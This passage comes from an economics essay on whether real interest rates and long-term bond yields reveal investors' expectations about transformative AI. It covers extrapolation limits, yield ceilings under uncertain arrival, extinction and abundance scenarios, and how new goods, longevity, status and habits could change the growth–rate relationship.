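To show that, critics would need an estimate whose whole interval lay below the break-even slope of 0.036. An estimate of exactly zero would need a standard error of about 0.018, less than half the smallest one in the 2023 draft. In the earlier example with one observation per decade, reaching that precision would take about 49,000 decades. The historical record is therefore far too short to refute the reply, even if it doesn't support it.

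The possibility that the slope is zero limits how much anyone can learn from low yields. Suppose someone thinks the slope has a one-in-four chance of being zero and a three-in-four chance of being 0.5. Before looking at bond prices, she gives even odds that investors are certain of 30 percent growth. She then finds that yields have not risen. If investors were certain of that growth and the slope were 0.5, yields would have risen by 14 points, so she can rule out that combination. The remaining possibilities are that investors expect the growth and the slope is zero (an initial probability of 12.5 percent) or that they do not expect it (50 percent). Her probability that they expect it therefore falls from 50 percent to 12.5/62.5, or 20 percent. Replacing 30 percent growth with 300 percent would not lower it further, because her remaining doubt is about whether growth affects yields at all.

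### Growth that starts later

So far the growth has started at once. Most forecasts of transformative AI put it years away, which dilutes the effect on a long-term yield. In the pricing formula that Andrews and Farboodi use, the value of a payment in thirty years is the expected product of thirty one-year discount factors. When future rates are certain, this makes the thirty-year yield an average of the thirty one-year rates. If growth rises in year s and stays high until the bond matures in year T, then

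rise in yield = slope × rise in growth × (T − s)/T

Growth that starts in year 15 therefore raises a thirty-year yield by half as much as growth that starts now. With a slope of 0.5, the yield rises by 14 points if the growth starts now, 7 if it starts in year 15, and 2.3 if it starts in year 25. The break-even slope, at which the yield rises by one point, increases from 0.036 for an immediate start to 0.07 for year 15 and 0.21 for year 25. A steady climb from 2 to 30 percent over the thirty years has the same effect as a jump in year 15, because average growth is the same.

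(The formula is exact for continuously compounded rates. With annual compounding, fifteen years at 3 percent followed by fifteen years at 31 percent give a yield of 16.2 percent, a little below the simple average of 17.)

In 2022, the researcher Ajeya Cotra updated her influential forecast for transformative AI, giving a median date of 2040. If investors had treated that date as certain, a thirty-year bond bought at the end of 2022 would have covered thirteen years of fast growth, so its yield would have risen by 13/30 of the full amount. That is 6.1 points with a slope of 0.5 and 2.3 points with a slope of 0.19. The second figure is close to the actual two-point rise in the thirty-year real yield in 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

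Investors can undo much of this dilution by comparing maturities. If growth will start in year 15, the fifteen-year yield should not move, and the whole effect should appear in the rate that bond prices imply for years 16 to 30. That implied rate is twice the thirty-year yield minus the fifteen-year yield. With a slope of 0.2 and an initial yield of 2 percent at both maturities, the thirty-year yield would rise to 4.8 percent and the implied rate to 7.6 percent, which recovers the full 5.6 points. But the calculation also doubles distortions in the thirty-year yield, so if thin trading adds half a point to that yield alone, it adds a full point to the implied rate.

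Even a smaller rise in yield can cause a large loss. With a slope of 0.19 and growth starting in year 15, the thirty-year yield rises by only 2.7 percentage points, but the bond loses about 55 percent of its value. An investor certain of the growth would have a strong reason to sell.

### Two curves that agree at ordinary growth rates

All of these figures and their intervals assume that the relationship stays linear. The standard errors don't account for the possibility that it bends at growth rates nobody has observed.

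King and Zeng's *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* illustrates the problem with presidential approval. An equation fitted to American data could estimate fairly reliably how approval changes when inflation rises by 2 percentage points. It would also produce an estimate and a confidence interval for a 200-point rise, but nobody should believe them. The extrapolation to AI is similarly large. A 28-point rise in growth is 56 times the largest change in a GDP forecast between surveys that Chow and colleagues kept in their main regressions. Their regressions in levels cover a wider range because they compare fast-growing countries with slow-growing ones, but ten-year growth forecasts are in single digits almost everywhere.

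King and Zeng also prove a general result. Take two models that give the same prediction at some point in the middle of the data, and suppose that their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂ in size. At a distance d from that point, their predictions can differ by as much as

(L₁ + L₂) × d

If both slopes can be anywhere between −1 and 1, two models that predict the same interest rate at 2 percent growth can differ by up to 2 percentage points at 3 percent growth and up to 56 points at 30 percent. The actual gap may be much smaller. If theory restricts the slopes to between 0 and 1, the largest possible gap at 30 percent growth falls to 28 points, but growth may still have no effect on interest rates.

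Consider a straight line and a gentle curve, where g is expected growth in percent and the entries are real rates in percent.

| Expected growth | 0% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line: 1 + 0.5g | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 11.0 | 16.0 |
| Curve: 1 + 0.6g − 0.02g² | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Between 0 and 5 percent growth, the line and the curve never differ by more than 0.13 percentage points. At 30 percent growth, the line predicts a real rate of 16 percent, while the curve predicts 1 percent, the same as it does for zero growth. If the line's slope had a standard error of 0.08, as in the levels regression of inflation-linked yields on GDP forecasts, the 95 percent interval for the line's prediction at 30 percent growth would be about 12 to 20 percent, far above the curve's prediction.

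More data of the same kind would hardly help. If growth were spread evenly between 0 and 5 percent and other influences moved the real interest rate by 2 percentage points, a fifty-fifty chance of detecting the bend would require about 11,000 independent observations. The largest regression in the 2023 draft has 2,036 observations, and they are not independent.

There is no obvious reason for interest rates to rise with growth up to 15 percent and then fall all the way back, as they do on this curve. But a more plausible curve can also bend away from the line. For example, 1 + 0.6g/(1 + 0.04g) flattens as growth increases. It stays within 0.12 points of the line up to 5 percent growth and reaches 9.2 percent at 30 percent growth. That is about 7 points above its level at 2 percent growth, compared with a rise of 14 points on the line. The curve could equally bend upward. The curve 1 + 0.4g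 + 0.02g² fits the ordinary range just as well and gives a real rate of 31 percent at 30 percent growth, so the straight line may also understate the effect.

King and Zeng (2007) point out in *When Can History Be Our Guide?* that choosing a better-fitting model cannot solve this, because all the candidates fit the observed range about equally well. Better data, better theory or a question closer to the evidence can help. But a closer question is little use to the defenders. Growth of 4 percent is within the historical range, but with a slope of 0.5 it would raise yields by just one percentage point, which ordinary movements in the bond market would hide. The predicted effect becomes unmistakable only at growth rates that the regressions do not test. To get better data, Chow and colleagues themselves call for studies of periods with larger differences in growth, such as the Industrial Revolution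 and the rise of the East Asian economies.

The remaining justification for extrapolating is theory. King and Zeng (2009) accept in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* that their warnings may be too cautious when a researcher's untestable assumptions happen to be correct. Someone with independent grounds to trust the Ramsey rule at 30 percent growth can use the historical estimates to set its slope and then extrapolate. Chow and colleagues do something close to this in their own predictions about AI, where they replace the line fitted to past data with the nonlinear equation behind the Ramsey rule and assume a slope of 1. But other theories give different answers. In Maresca's model, according to the abstract reproduced on Marginal Revolution, AI slightly lowers yields at every maturity, even if the economy adopts it very quickly.

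## If arrival is uncertain, does faster growth keep raising yields?

Multiplying a slope by 28 points of growth assumes that every investor is certain the growth will come. If investors are unsure, faster growth raises long-term yields only up to a limit that depends on how likely they think the growth is.

The bond that promises 100 dollars of today's purchasing power in thirty years would sell for 44.30 dollars if everyone knew that AI would never speed up growth. If everyone knew that growth would jump from 1.8 to 30 percent in year 15, it would sell for about 64 cents (with a slope of 1), because its owners would have little use for another 100 dollars by then. If the jump has a 50 percent chance of happening, the price is the average of the two, or 22.47 dollars. Almost all of that value comes from the case in which growth doesn't jump, so even growth of 1,000 percent a year after the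 jump could only lower the price to 22.15 dollars. The bond would then yield about 5.2 percent, compared with 2.75 percent if growth were certain not to jump.

### Where the ceiling comes from

In the pricing theory that Andrews and Farboodi use, the price of a bond is an average over possible futures. In each future, the promised unit of consumption has some value to its owner, which depends on her marginal utility at the time and on her impatience. Let p be the arrival probability, meaning here the chance that transformative AI arrives in year s, before the bond matures in year T. With probability 1 − p, growth stays at its usual rate g throughout, and the unit is worth

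exp(−(ρ + γg)T)

in today's terms. With probability p, growth rises by Δg in year s and stays there. Consumption in year T is then larger by a factor of exp(Δg(T − s)), so the unit is worth only a fraction x of what it would be worth without AI:

x = exp(−γΔg(T − s))

The average of the two values is the price:

price = exp(−(ρ + γg)T) × [1 − p(1 − x)]

A continuously compounded yield is minus the logarithm of the price, divided by T. The possibility of AI therefore changes the yield by

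rise in yield = −(1/T) ln[1 − p(1 − x)]

If p is 1, this reduces to the linear formula, γΔg(T − s)/T. If p is less than 1, the rise has a maximum. As growth becomes very large, x falls toward zero but cannot go below it, so the rise can never exceed

yield ceiling = −(1/T) ln(1 − p)

The ceiling doesn't depend on the growth rate or the slope. For a thirty-year bond and an even chance of arrival, it is 2.31 percentage points. The next table shows how close the yield comes to this ceiling when faster growth would start in year 15 and growth is otherwise 1.8 percent. The last column multiplies the slope by the average expected rise in growth when the faster rate is 30 percent. That average is 7.05 points, which is the 28.2-point rise halved for the even chance of arrival and halved again because faster growth would cover only half of the bond's life.

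| Slope | Growth of 10% | Growth of 20% | Growth of 30% | Growth of 100% | Slope × average rise, at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 1.62 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 1.12 | 2.14 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.55 | 1.93 | 2.31 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 2.31 | 7.1 |

With growth of 30 percent, reducing the slope from 1 to 0.1 cuts the rise in yields from 2.26 to 0.63 percentage points, so a tenfold smaller slope reduces the response less than fourfold. At a slope of 1, fifteen years of such growth removes more than 98 percent of the payment's value, so a steeper slope could remove very little more. At a slope of 0.1, the payment keeps 66 percent of its value. Simple multiplication therefore comes close to the right answer at a slope of 0.1 but gives three times the right answer at a slope of 1.

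Each extra point of growth also raises the yield by less. With a slope of 1, the yield gets nine tenths of the way to the ceiling when growth rises by about 18 points, so it hardly matters whether investors expect an AI economy to grow by 30 percent or by 60. Getting that far takes 35 extra points of growth with a slope of 0.5, and 176 with a slope of 0.1. Beyond these levels, the yield depends on how likely investors think transformative AI is and when they expect it. If the growth started in year 25 instead of year 15, the yield would rise by 1.6 points with a slope of 1 and 30 percent growth, because the payment would still have a quarter of its usual value after five years of fast growth.

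A small slope therefore weakens the reply that enormous growth would outweigh everything else, but by less than the linear calculation suggests. The bigger problem for that reply is that it can no longer rely on the sheer size of the growth, which was its main strength. If investors put the probability of arrival at 10 percent, no growth rate can add more than 0.35 points to the thirty-year yield. Adding 5 points would require a probability of at least 78 percent, and adding 10 points would require at least 95 percent. The thirty-year real yield rose by 3.15 points between the start of 2022 and March 2026, a rise that already has other plausible explanations. An even chance of explosive growth by the 2040s would add less than that.

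The formula can be rearranged to give the highest probability of arrival consistent with a low yield. Suppose someone is confident that AI has added no more than one percentage point to the thirty-year yield. If fast growth would start in year 15 at 30 percent a year, then with a slope of 1, investors think the probability of arrival is at most 26 percent. The limit is 29 percent with a slope of 0.5, 45 percent with a slope of 0.2, and 75 percent with a slope of 0.1. The evidence is therefore about equally strong for slopes between 0.5 and 1, but weakens quickly below 0.5.

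### Why averaging growth rates goes wrong

Economists who study climate policy faced the same problem earlier. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) asked how to value costs and benefits centuries ahead when nobody knows what interest rates will be. He showed that one should average the discount factors (the present values of a future dollar under each possible rate) rather than the rates themselves.

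Suppose the right discount rate for the next two centuries is either 1 percent or 7 percent, with equal odds. At 1 percent, a dollar in 200 years is worth 13.5 cents today, and at 7 percent it is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. The average of these two values is 6.8 cents, which corresponds to a single rate of about 1.35 percent. Discounting at the average rate of 4 percent would value the dollar at a thirtieth of a cent, about 200 times too little.

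In general, if scenario j has probability pⱼ and its discount factor for year t is aⱼ(t), the correct rate in year t is an average of the scenarios' rates, weighted in proportion to pⱼaⱼ(t). Discount factors shrink faster in high-rate scenarios, so those scenarios lose weight as t increases, and in the limit only the lowest rate counts. Weitzman took the possible rates as given and assumed that the project's payoff was independent of the scenario. A safe bond meets that condition because it promises the same payment in every scenario. The result has influenced policy. The British and French governments discount the distant future at declining rates, and Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014), in *Declining Discount Rates*, considered whether the US government should do the same.

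With transformative AI, the low-rate scenario is the one in which it never arrives. In the example with an even chance of 30 percent growth from year 15 and a slope of 1, short-term rates would be 31 percent with AI and 2.8 percent without it. The rate that today's bond prices imply for a very short loan in some future year is a weighted average of these two, and the weight on AI falls quickly:

| Time of the loan | Weight on the AI scenario | Implied short-term rate |
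|---|---|---|
| Just after year 15 | 50% | 16.9% |
| Year 20 | 20% | 8.3% |
| Year 25 | 5.6% | 4.4% |
| Year 30 | 1.4% | 3.2% |

An implied rate of 3.2 percent for year 30 is consistent with an even chance that the economy will by then have been growing by 30 percent a year for fifteen years, though it would look like a forecast of ordinary growth. The effect is concentrated just after the expected arrival date, so the most distant rates are not the best place to look for it. Comparing the fifteen-year and thirty-year yields helps somewhat, because the average implied rate for years 16 to 30 can rise by up to 4.6 percentage points, twice as much as the thirty-year yield can. The yield on a fifty-year bond can rise by at most 1.4 points, because the same loss of value is spread over more years.

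### A model with a chance of arrival every year

Investors do not know the arrival date either. In their forum post, Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI can arrive in any year. The yearly probabilities come from Cotra's 2022 forecast: 2 percent until 2030, 3 percent through 2036 and 4 percent through 2052. If AI arrives, the model gives it a 15 percent chance of being misaligned, in which case it kills everyone. That chance is the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. If AI arrives and is aligned, growth jumps to 30 percent a year. Without AI, growth stays at 1.8 percent. Impatience is 1 percent and the slope is 1.

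The model gives a real rate of 2.8 percent at every maturity when there is no chance of AI, and the thirty-year rate rises to 5.9 percent with the Cotra probabilities. Chow and colleagues then varied the timeline. The table compares their results with the ceiling for each timeline. The ceilings use annual compounding to match their figures.

| Chance of arrival | Rise in the thirty-year rate (points) | Ceiling (points) |
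|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 | 15.3 |

The ceilings in the last two rows are high because the yearly probability stays the same after the date shown. A 50 percent chance of arrival within five years then becomes a 98 percent chance within thirty. When the arrival probability is spread over the years like this, the ceiling is roughly the average yearly probability. The Cotra probabilities average 3.3 percent a year, so they can add little more than 3.3 percentage points to the yield.

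The chance that AI has not arrived after thirty years is 0.98⁷ × 0.97⁷ × 0.96¹⁶, or 36.5 percent, so the exact ceiling is −ln(0.365)/30, or 3.36 points. Adding this to the 2.8 percent baseline with annual compounding gives 1.028 × 1.0342 = 1.063, a yield of 6.3 percent. Chow and colleagues report the same figure for the case in which AI is certain to be misaligned, when a bond is worth nothing to anyone after arrival. If AI is certain to be aligned and brings growth of 30 percent, their model gives 5.8 percent. That is 3.0 of the 3.5 points possible, so even infinite growth would add only another half a point.

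Chow and colleagues conclude that financial markets do not expect any timeline as short as Cotra's. That conclusion depends on the slope, but they report results only for a slope of 1. With the same probabilities and aligned AI, the rise would be 2.9 points with a slope of 1, about 2.3 with a slope of 0.5, 1.3 with 0.2, and 0.7 with 0.1. A rise of 2.3 points should still be visible over several years, but one of 0.7 points would be easy to miss.

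The slope matters even more for the shortest timelines, where AI is nearly certain to arrive before the bond matures and the ceiling has little effect. With an even chance of aligned AI within five years, the predicted rise in yields is about 12 percentage points at a slope of 1, 3.7 at a slope of 0.2 and 1.9 at a slope of 0.1. Chow and colleagues describe markets as "decisively rejecting" such timelines. The data support that description if the slope is near 1, but at a slope of 0.1 the predicted rise would be smaller than the one in 2022.

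### Extinction and limitless abundance

The model's result barely changes as the chance of misalignment goes from 0 to 100 percent, even though people are extraordinarily wealthy at 0 percent and extinct at 100 percent. This is because a bond payment is useless in both cases, since nobody is alive to spend it after extinction and nobody needs it when wealth is limitless. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, call these outcomes "doom" and "bliss" and prove that, in their model, beliefs about them have identical effects on the price of every asset. A high yield could therefore mean that investors are either very hopeful or terrified.

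The risk of extinction can raise interest rates even without growth. In an example from Chow and colleagues, humanity has a 50 percent chance of going extinct next year, and otherwise your income stays the same. If you borrow 10 dollars for a year at zero interest, you expect to repay only 5, because there is a 50 percent chance you will be dead. You would want to keep borrowing until the rate reached 100 percent. Spread over thirty years, the same 50 percent risk raises the annual interest rate by only 2.31 percentage points.

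Extinction and abundance have similar effects on yields only if abundance pushes marginal utility close to zero. Extinction makes x exactly zero whatever the slope. Fifteen years of 30 percent growth make x about 0.015, which is close to zero, if the slope is 1, but 0.66 if the slope is 0.1. With the smaller slope, an even chance of the boom adds 0.63 points to the thirty-year yield, while an even chance of extinction adds 2.31. So if the true slope is as small as some of the historical estimates, low yields are much better evidence against a high risk of extinction than against explosive growth.

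(Direct evidence on extinction risk is scarce. Chow and colleagues rely mostly on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few papers also find that people who saw a greater risk of nuclear war saved less. All this supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but none of it measures the effect on interest rates.)

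Comparing asset prices can distinguish some beliefs about the future, but it can't show whether investors expect doom or bliss. In the 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi consider two assets that pay out on the same date, such as an ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one. If the chance that payments become useless, whether through doom or bliss, rises from zero to 30 percent, both prices fall by 30 percent and their ratio stays the same. So a change in the ratio must come from beliefs about the futures in which money still matters.

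The forum post *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* draws a different conclusion from the same equivalence. The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, holds that prices reflect all public information. According to the post, an investor who expects AI soon gains little from betting on it, because the bet ties up her money until she is either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter, so she would do better to spend more now. This is a good objection to bets that pay only after AI arrives. But an investor who bets against long-term bonds can also profit earlier, if other investors come to share her view and yields rise while money is still useful. Chow and colleagues have this earlier profit in mind, and accept that it would never come if misaligned AI arrived overnight.

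### When uncertainty lowers yields

In the scenarios so far, AI either makes people richer or ends the need for money. If it could also make them poorer, yields might fall. Suppose someone consumes 100 units now and will consume either 50 or 150 later, with equal odds. With a slope of 1, marginal utility doubles in the bad case and falls by a third in the good one. On average, a bond payment is worth a third more to her than if she were certain of consuming 100, although her expected consumption is the same. She therefore saves more, which economists call precautionary saving, and this pushes interest rates down.

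Chow and colleagues state the general condition in their 2023 draft. News that raises consumption in some futures and lowers it in none must raise the real rate. News that raises it in some and lowers it in others can move the rate either way, because the poorer futures count for more. If growth follows a bell curve (in logarithms) with mean g and variance Var, the Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²Var

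The last term is the effect of precautionary saving. It grows with the square of the slope, so a steeper slope strengthens the response to risk more than the response to expected growth.

It is tempting to apply this formula to transformative AI, since the possibility of AI raises both the mean and the variance of growth, but the answer is badly wrong. In the example with an even chance of 30 percent growth from year 15, the logarithm of consumption in year 30 is 4.23 higher if AI arrives and unchanged if it does not. The mean increase is 2.115 and the variance is 2.115², or 4.47. With a slope of 1, the formula gives a change in the thirty-year yield of

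(2.115 − ½ × 4.47)/30 ≈ −0.4 percentage points

The exact answer is a rise of 2.26 points. The formula gets the sign wrong because it replaces two possible outcomes with a bell curve that has the same mean and variance. That curve implies a 16 percent chance that people will be poorer in year 30 than they would have been without AI, and a 2 percent chance that they will lose at least 88 percent of their consumption. These losses are impossible in the example, but they dominate the formula's average because marginal utility is so high when people are poor. The formula is much more accurate for small slopes. At a slope of 0.2, it gives a rise of 1.11 points, compared with the exact 1.12.

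Real disasters would affect yields in the same way as the imaginary ones in the formula. A boom of any size can at most reduce the value of a payment to zero in the futures where it happens, but a slump can multiply that value many times. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of bringing limitless abundance and a 10 percent chance of causing a slump. Their effects on yields cancel out if the slump doubles marginal utility. With a slope of 1, this takes a 50 percent fall in consumption, but with a slope of 2 a 29 percent fall is enough, and with a slope of 5 a 13 percent fall. Larger slumps would lower yields on balance, and no amount of extra growth in the good outcome could reverse this. A disaster that people survive also affects bonds differently from extinction, because as long as the government still pays, the survivors badly need the money.

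Even an undramatic bad outcome can hold yields down if it lasts. At a slope of 1, a 28 percent chance that growth stops for thirty years would cancel the effect on yields of a 20 percent chance of limitless abundance. At a slope of 2, a 10 percent chance would be enough. Chow and colleagues tested a milder version by adding a 20 percent chance, which they consider unrealistically high, that the economy stops growing for good at some point before 2053. With the Cotra probabilities, the thirty-year rate then rises by 2.1 points instead of 3.1, about a third less.

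AI could also make the economy richer while making the people who buy bonds poorer. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models an AI singularity that has some chance of occurring each year and, if it does not cause extinction, shifts consumption from ordinary households to the owners of private AI companies. Whether these households want more or fewer bonds depends on whether economic growth makes up for their smaller share. At a slope of 1, an even chance that their consumption halves would lower the thirty-year yield by 1.35 points, however fast total output grew. Something similar may happen in Maresca's 2026 model, where the safe rate falls to nearly zero. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent, which suggests they find the AI economy very risky.

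Inequality can also raise yields. The yield ceiling assumes that wealth is useful only for the consumption it buys. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) instead assumes that households' wealth when transformative AI is invented determines how much of the automated labour they will control. With arrival dates based on current forecasts, this substantially raises interest rates before AI arrives. Chow and colleagues give another reason to expect higher rates even if the gains are unequal. Wealthy investors have the most influence on asset prices, so if they expect to become much richer, their reluctance to save should matter most. Whether inequality raises or lowers yields therefore depends on whether the investors who set bond prices expect to be among the winners.

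## Would the slope stay the same at twenty or thirty percent growth?

The constant slope in the Ramsey rule comes from assuming that marginal utility equals consumption to the power −γ. Under this assumption, each doubling of consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by the same proportion, whether a person starts from $10,000 a year or $10 million. The cut is 29 percent with a slope of 0.5, 50 percent with a slope of 1 and 75 percent with a slope of 2.

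Economists use this form partly for convenience and partly because it fits a broad historical pattern. People in rich countries have become far richer at a fairly steady pace, without a matching drift in interest rates. But this pattern is only weak evidence that the slope is constant. If the slope had doubled from 0.5 to 1 as Americans grew richer, then at 2 percent growth the real rate would have risen by one point over more than a century, and nobody could pick out such a drift among wars, inflations and changes in monetary policy. At 30 percent growth, the same change in slope would raise the real rate by 15 points.

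### From growth rates to levels of consumption

If marginal utility takes some other form, the slope depends on how much people already consume. At any level of consumption, it is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. The yield on a long-term bond then becomes

yield = ρ + average slope × average growth

where the average slope covers all the levels of consumption that people pass through before the bond matures.

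The total rise in consumption over the life of a loan matters here, rather than the speed of growth. One year of 30 percent growth raises consumption as much as thirteen years of 2 percent growth, so a one-year loan during an AI boom involves a familiar change in living standards. A thirty-year bond would involve an unfamiliar one, because thirty years at 30 percent would multiply consumption by about 2,600. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023), reports that American GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870, which a boom would match in eleven years. It also puts modern American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries, a gap the boom would cover in fifteen years. Nobody has observed how people value money beyond that range. The economist Philip Trammell (2026) writes in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that he has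 "no idea" how people would weigh more variety against larger quantities after 25 years of such growth.

For 30 percent growth to move the thirty-year yield by less than it rose between the start of 2022 and March 2026, the slope would have to flatten to an average of less than about 0.11. With a slope that low, people made 2,600 times richer by thirty years of such growth would still value an extra dollar at more than two fifths of what they do now.

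### New goods

New products could keep extra money valuable. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would find that each extra horse adds less to a person's utility, which approaches a ceiling. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else, so new products must have raised the ceiling. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) give the example of Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously wealthy but died in 1836 of an infection that more of the goods available then would not have cured.

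In Trammell's model, people spread their consumption evenly over the available products, and the value of an extra dollar depends on consumption per product. If consumption and the range of products both double, an extra dollar is worth as much as before. The Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + γ(g − n)

where n is the annual growth of the product range. Only products that differ enough from existing ones count towards n. A loaf of bread twice the usual size does not, because people could already buy two loaves.

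Suppose impatience is 1 percent, γ is 2, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and the product range grows by 1.5 percent. The real rate is then 1 + 2 × (2 − 1.5), or 2 percent. An economist who ignored new products would estimate a slope of only 0.5. If consumption growth jumps to 30 percent, the real rate depends on how fast the product range grows.

| Growth of the product range | Real rate at 30% consumption growth |
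|---|---|
| 1.5% (unchanged) | 58% |
| 22.5% (same share of growth as before) | 16% |
| 28% | 5% |
| 30% | 1% |
| 31% | −1% |

New goods can therefore make the slope either steeper or flatter than history suggests. If AI mainly produced more of what people already buy, the real rate would rise by 56 percentage points, twice the rise in growth. The slope stays at 0.5 only if variety keeps its historical share of growth. For the boom to leave real rates unchanged, the product range would have to grow almost as fast as consumption. Decker's argument that better goods could lower interest rates requires it to grow slightly faster.

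Chow and colleagues accept in their 2023 draft that new goods could break the link entirely if they kept marginal utility high forever. A commenter on the forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* argues that new goods have so far "significantly mitigated but not overturned" the fall in marginal utility. If so, investors who expected AI to make them much richer would still expect an extra dollar to matter less, and low rates would remain evidence that most investors do not expect AI to do so. The second row of the table fits that view, because the real rate still reaches 16 percent when new goods offset three quarters of the effect of growth.

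AI could break with this pattern, because it could invent products as well as make them. But even constant invention need not hold interest rates down. Trammell describes an economy, loosely based on books, in which the utility from each product has a limit. Every product eventually becomes free, and people move their spending to newer ones that are still scarce. Measured consumption grows at a constant 400 percent a year (all rates here are continuously compounded). People always spend the same number of dollars, and an extra dollar always brings the same satisfaction, so the nominal interest rate equals the rate of impatience, say 1 percent. But prices fall at 400 percent a year, so the real rate is 401 percent. The ordinary Ramsey rule with a slope of 1 gives the same result.

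The example shows why inflation-linked bonds could lose value even when there are many new products. If the goods in the price index become almost free, the bonds pay almost nothing in dollars. New products protect bondholders only if those payments can still buy a worthwhile amount of them.

Measured growth may also be lower in the futures where new goods matter most. Suppose food production grows by 5 percent a year and someone invents the string quartet, whose output grows by 1 percent. As people's appetite for food is satisfied, they spend more of their income on music, and GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent even though everyone is better off. Trammell argues that a rapid increase in the variety of goods could similarly hold down GDP growth after AI automates the economy. If so, the last rows of the table may describe few of the futures in which GDP grows by 30 percent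 a year.

To estimate how much new goods have mattered, Trammell and Jones use the Ramsey rule in reverse, inferring changes in marginal utility from interest rates. If people save sensibly, their marginal utility grows each year by their rate of impatience minus the interest rate. With impatience at 1 percent and an average real interest rate of 0.9 percent from 1940 to 2024, marginal utility rose by 0.1 percent a year. Consumption meanwhile grew by about 2 percent a year, so the average slope was roughly zero. If the slope stayed there at 30 percent growth, the reply that enormous growth would overwhelm everything else would fail.

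However, the 1940s strongly affect this result. The average real rate in that decade was −3.9 percent, while the US government was holding down its borrowing costs. Without the 1940s, marginal utility falls by about 0.6 percent a year, which gives an average slope of 0.3. The choice of interest rate matters even more. Trammell and Jones use the Treasury bill rate plus one point, because investors accept a low return on bills in exchange for their convenience. Adding four points instead would give an average slope of about 1.5. Trammell and Jones note that it would also imply that lifetime utility has more than halved since 1940, whereas their main estimate is that it has risen more than fivefold. The method also assumes that interest rates reveal marginal utility, so it cannot test that assumption.

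### Longer lives

Extra years of life could keep money valuable for longer than extra possessions could. Jones values a year of life for a typical American at about $250,000, or roughly six times annual consumption of $40,000. If AI medicine offered additional healthy years at $1 million each, few people would buy them at today's incomes. But with γ equal to 1, a year of life would be worth $1 million to someone whose consumption had grown about 3.5-fold, which takes less than five years at 30 percent growth. She would then spend any further gains on more years, so the value of an extra dollar to her would stay at about 1/3.5 of what it is today.

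The slope would be 1 for the first few years of 30 percent growth and zero afterwards. Thirty years of such growth would therefore raise the thirty-year yield from 3 percent, its level under ordinary growth, to about 5 percent. If the slope stayed at 1 throughout, the yield would reach 31 percent.

This result depends on an unlimited supply of extra years at a constant price. In the comments on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, one participant suggests that longer lifespans would raise marginal utility. Another replies that this depends on how much more the second added century costs than the first, and on how heavily people discount the future. If they discount it at 1 percent a year, a year of life that begins a century from now is worth 37 percent of a year now, and one that begins in two centuries is worth 14 percent. Even an endless life would be worth only as much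 as 100 undiscounted years. People could therefore become satiated with longevity too, although much later than with cars or holidays.

If longer life cost almost nothing, as with a cheap vaccine, money would not become more valuable in this way, but people might still save more because they expected to live longer. Trammell and Jones add the mortality rate, about 1 percent a year, to impatience in a version of their calculation without annuities. Eliminating the risk of death entirely would therefore lower the real rate by about one point at any growth rate, which is small next to the effect of a boom.

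### Neighbours and habits

People may also want money to keep up with others. Chow and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which utility depends only on the difference between a person's consumption and the average. If AI makes everyone richer by the same amount, these differences do not change, and an extra dollar is worth as much as before. The slope is then zero, so 30 percent growth has no effect on interest rates.

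But this conclusion depends on people comparing themselves in dollars. Ratios are surely closer to how people compare themselves, since a $1,000 lead that is obvious among people who live on $10,000 a year would go unnoticed among people who live on $10 million. If people care about the ratio and everyone becomes ten times richer, it takes ten times as many dollars to get 1 percent ahead of the neighbours, so an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much. Marginal utility then falls in proportion to average consumption, and the slope is exactly 1, however strongly people care about status.

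In a mixed case, utility depends on a person's own consumption divided by average consumption to the power α, where α runs from 0 (no interest in others) to 1 (only the ratio matters). The slope is then

γ − α(γ − 1)

If γ is 3, the slope falls from 3 to 2 when α is one half, and to 1 when α is 1. Concern for relative position moves the slope towards 1 but not below it, so it is a poor explanation for a slope near zero unless absolute differences between people remain as important when everyone is thousands of times richer.

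Habits work similarly, except that people compare their consumption with what they are used to. As Trammell explains, someone whose income tripled today would hardly know what to do with the money, but someone who expects it to triple over thirty years also expects to acquire expensive tastes. According to the studies Chow and colleagues cite, real rates still rise with growth when people form habits from their own past consumption.

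Habits that adjust slowly can even make interest rates respond more steeply to growth. Suppose people value only their consumption above 90 percent of last year's average, and marginal utility is inversely proportional to that surplus. After steady growth of 2 percent, a person who consumes 100 units has a surplus of about 12. If growth jumps to 30 percent, she will consume 130 next year against a standard of 90, so her surplus will more than triple to 40. She would need an interest rate of about 240 percent to lend for that year, compared with 31 percent without habits. Her standard would then rise with consumption, so the habit would add only about three points to the thirty-year yield.

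### Utility with an upper limit

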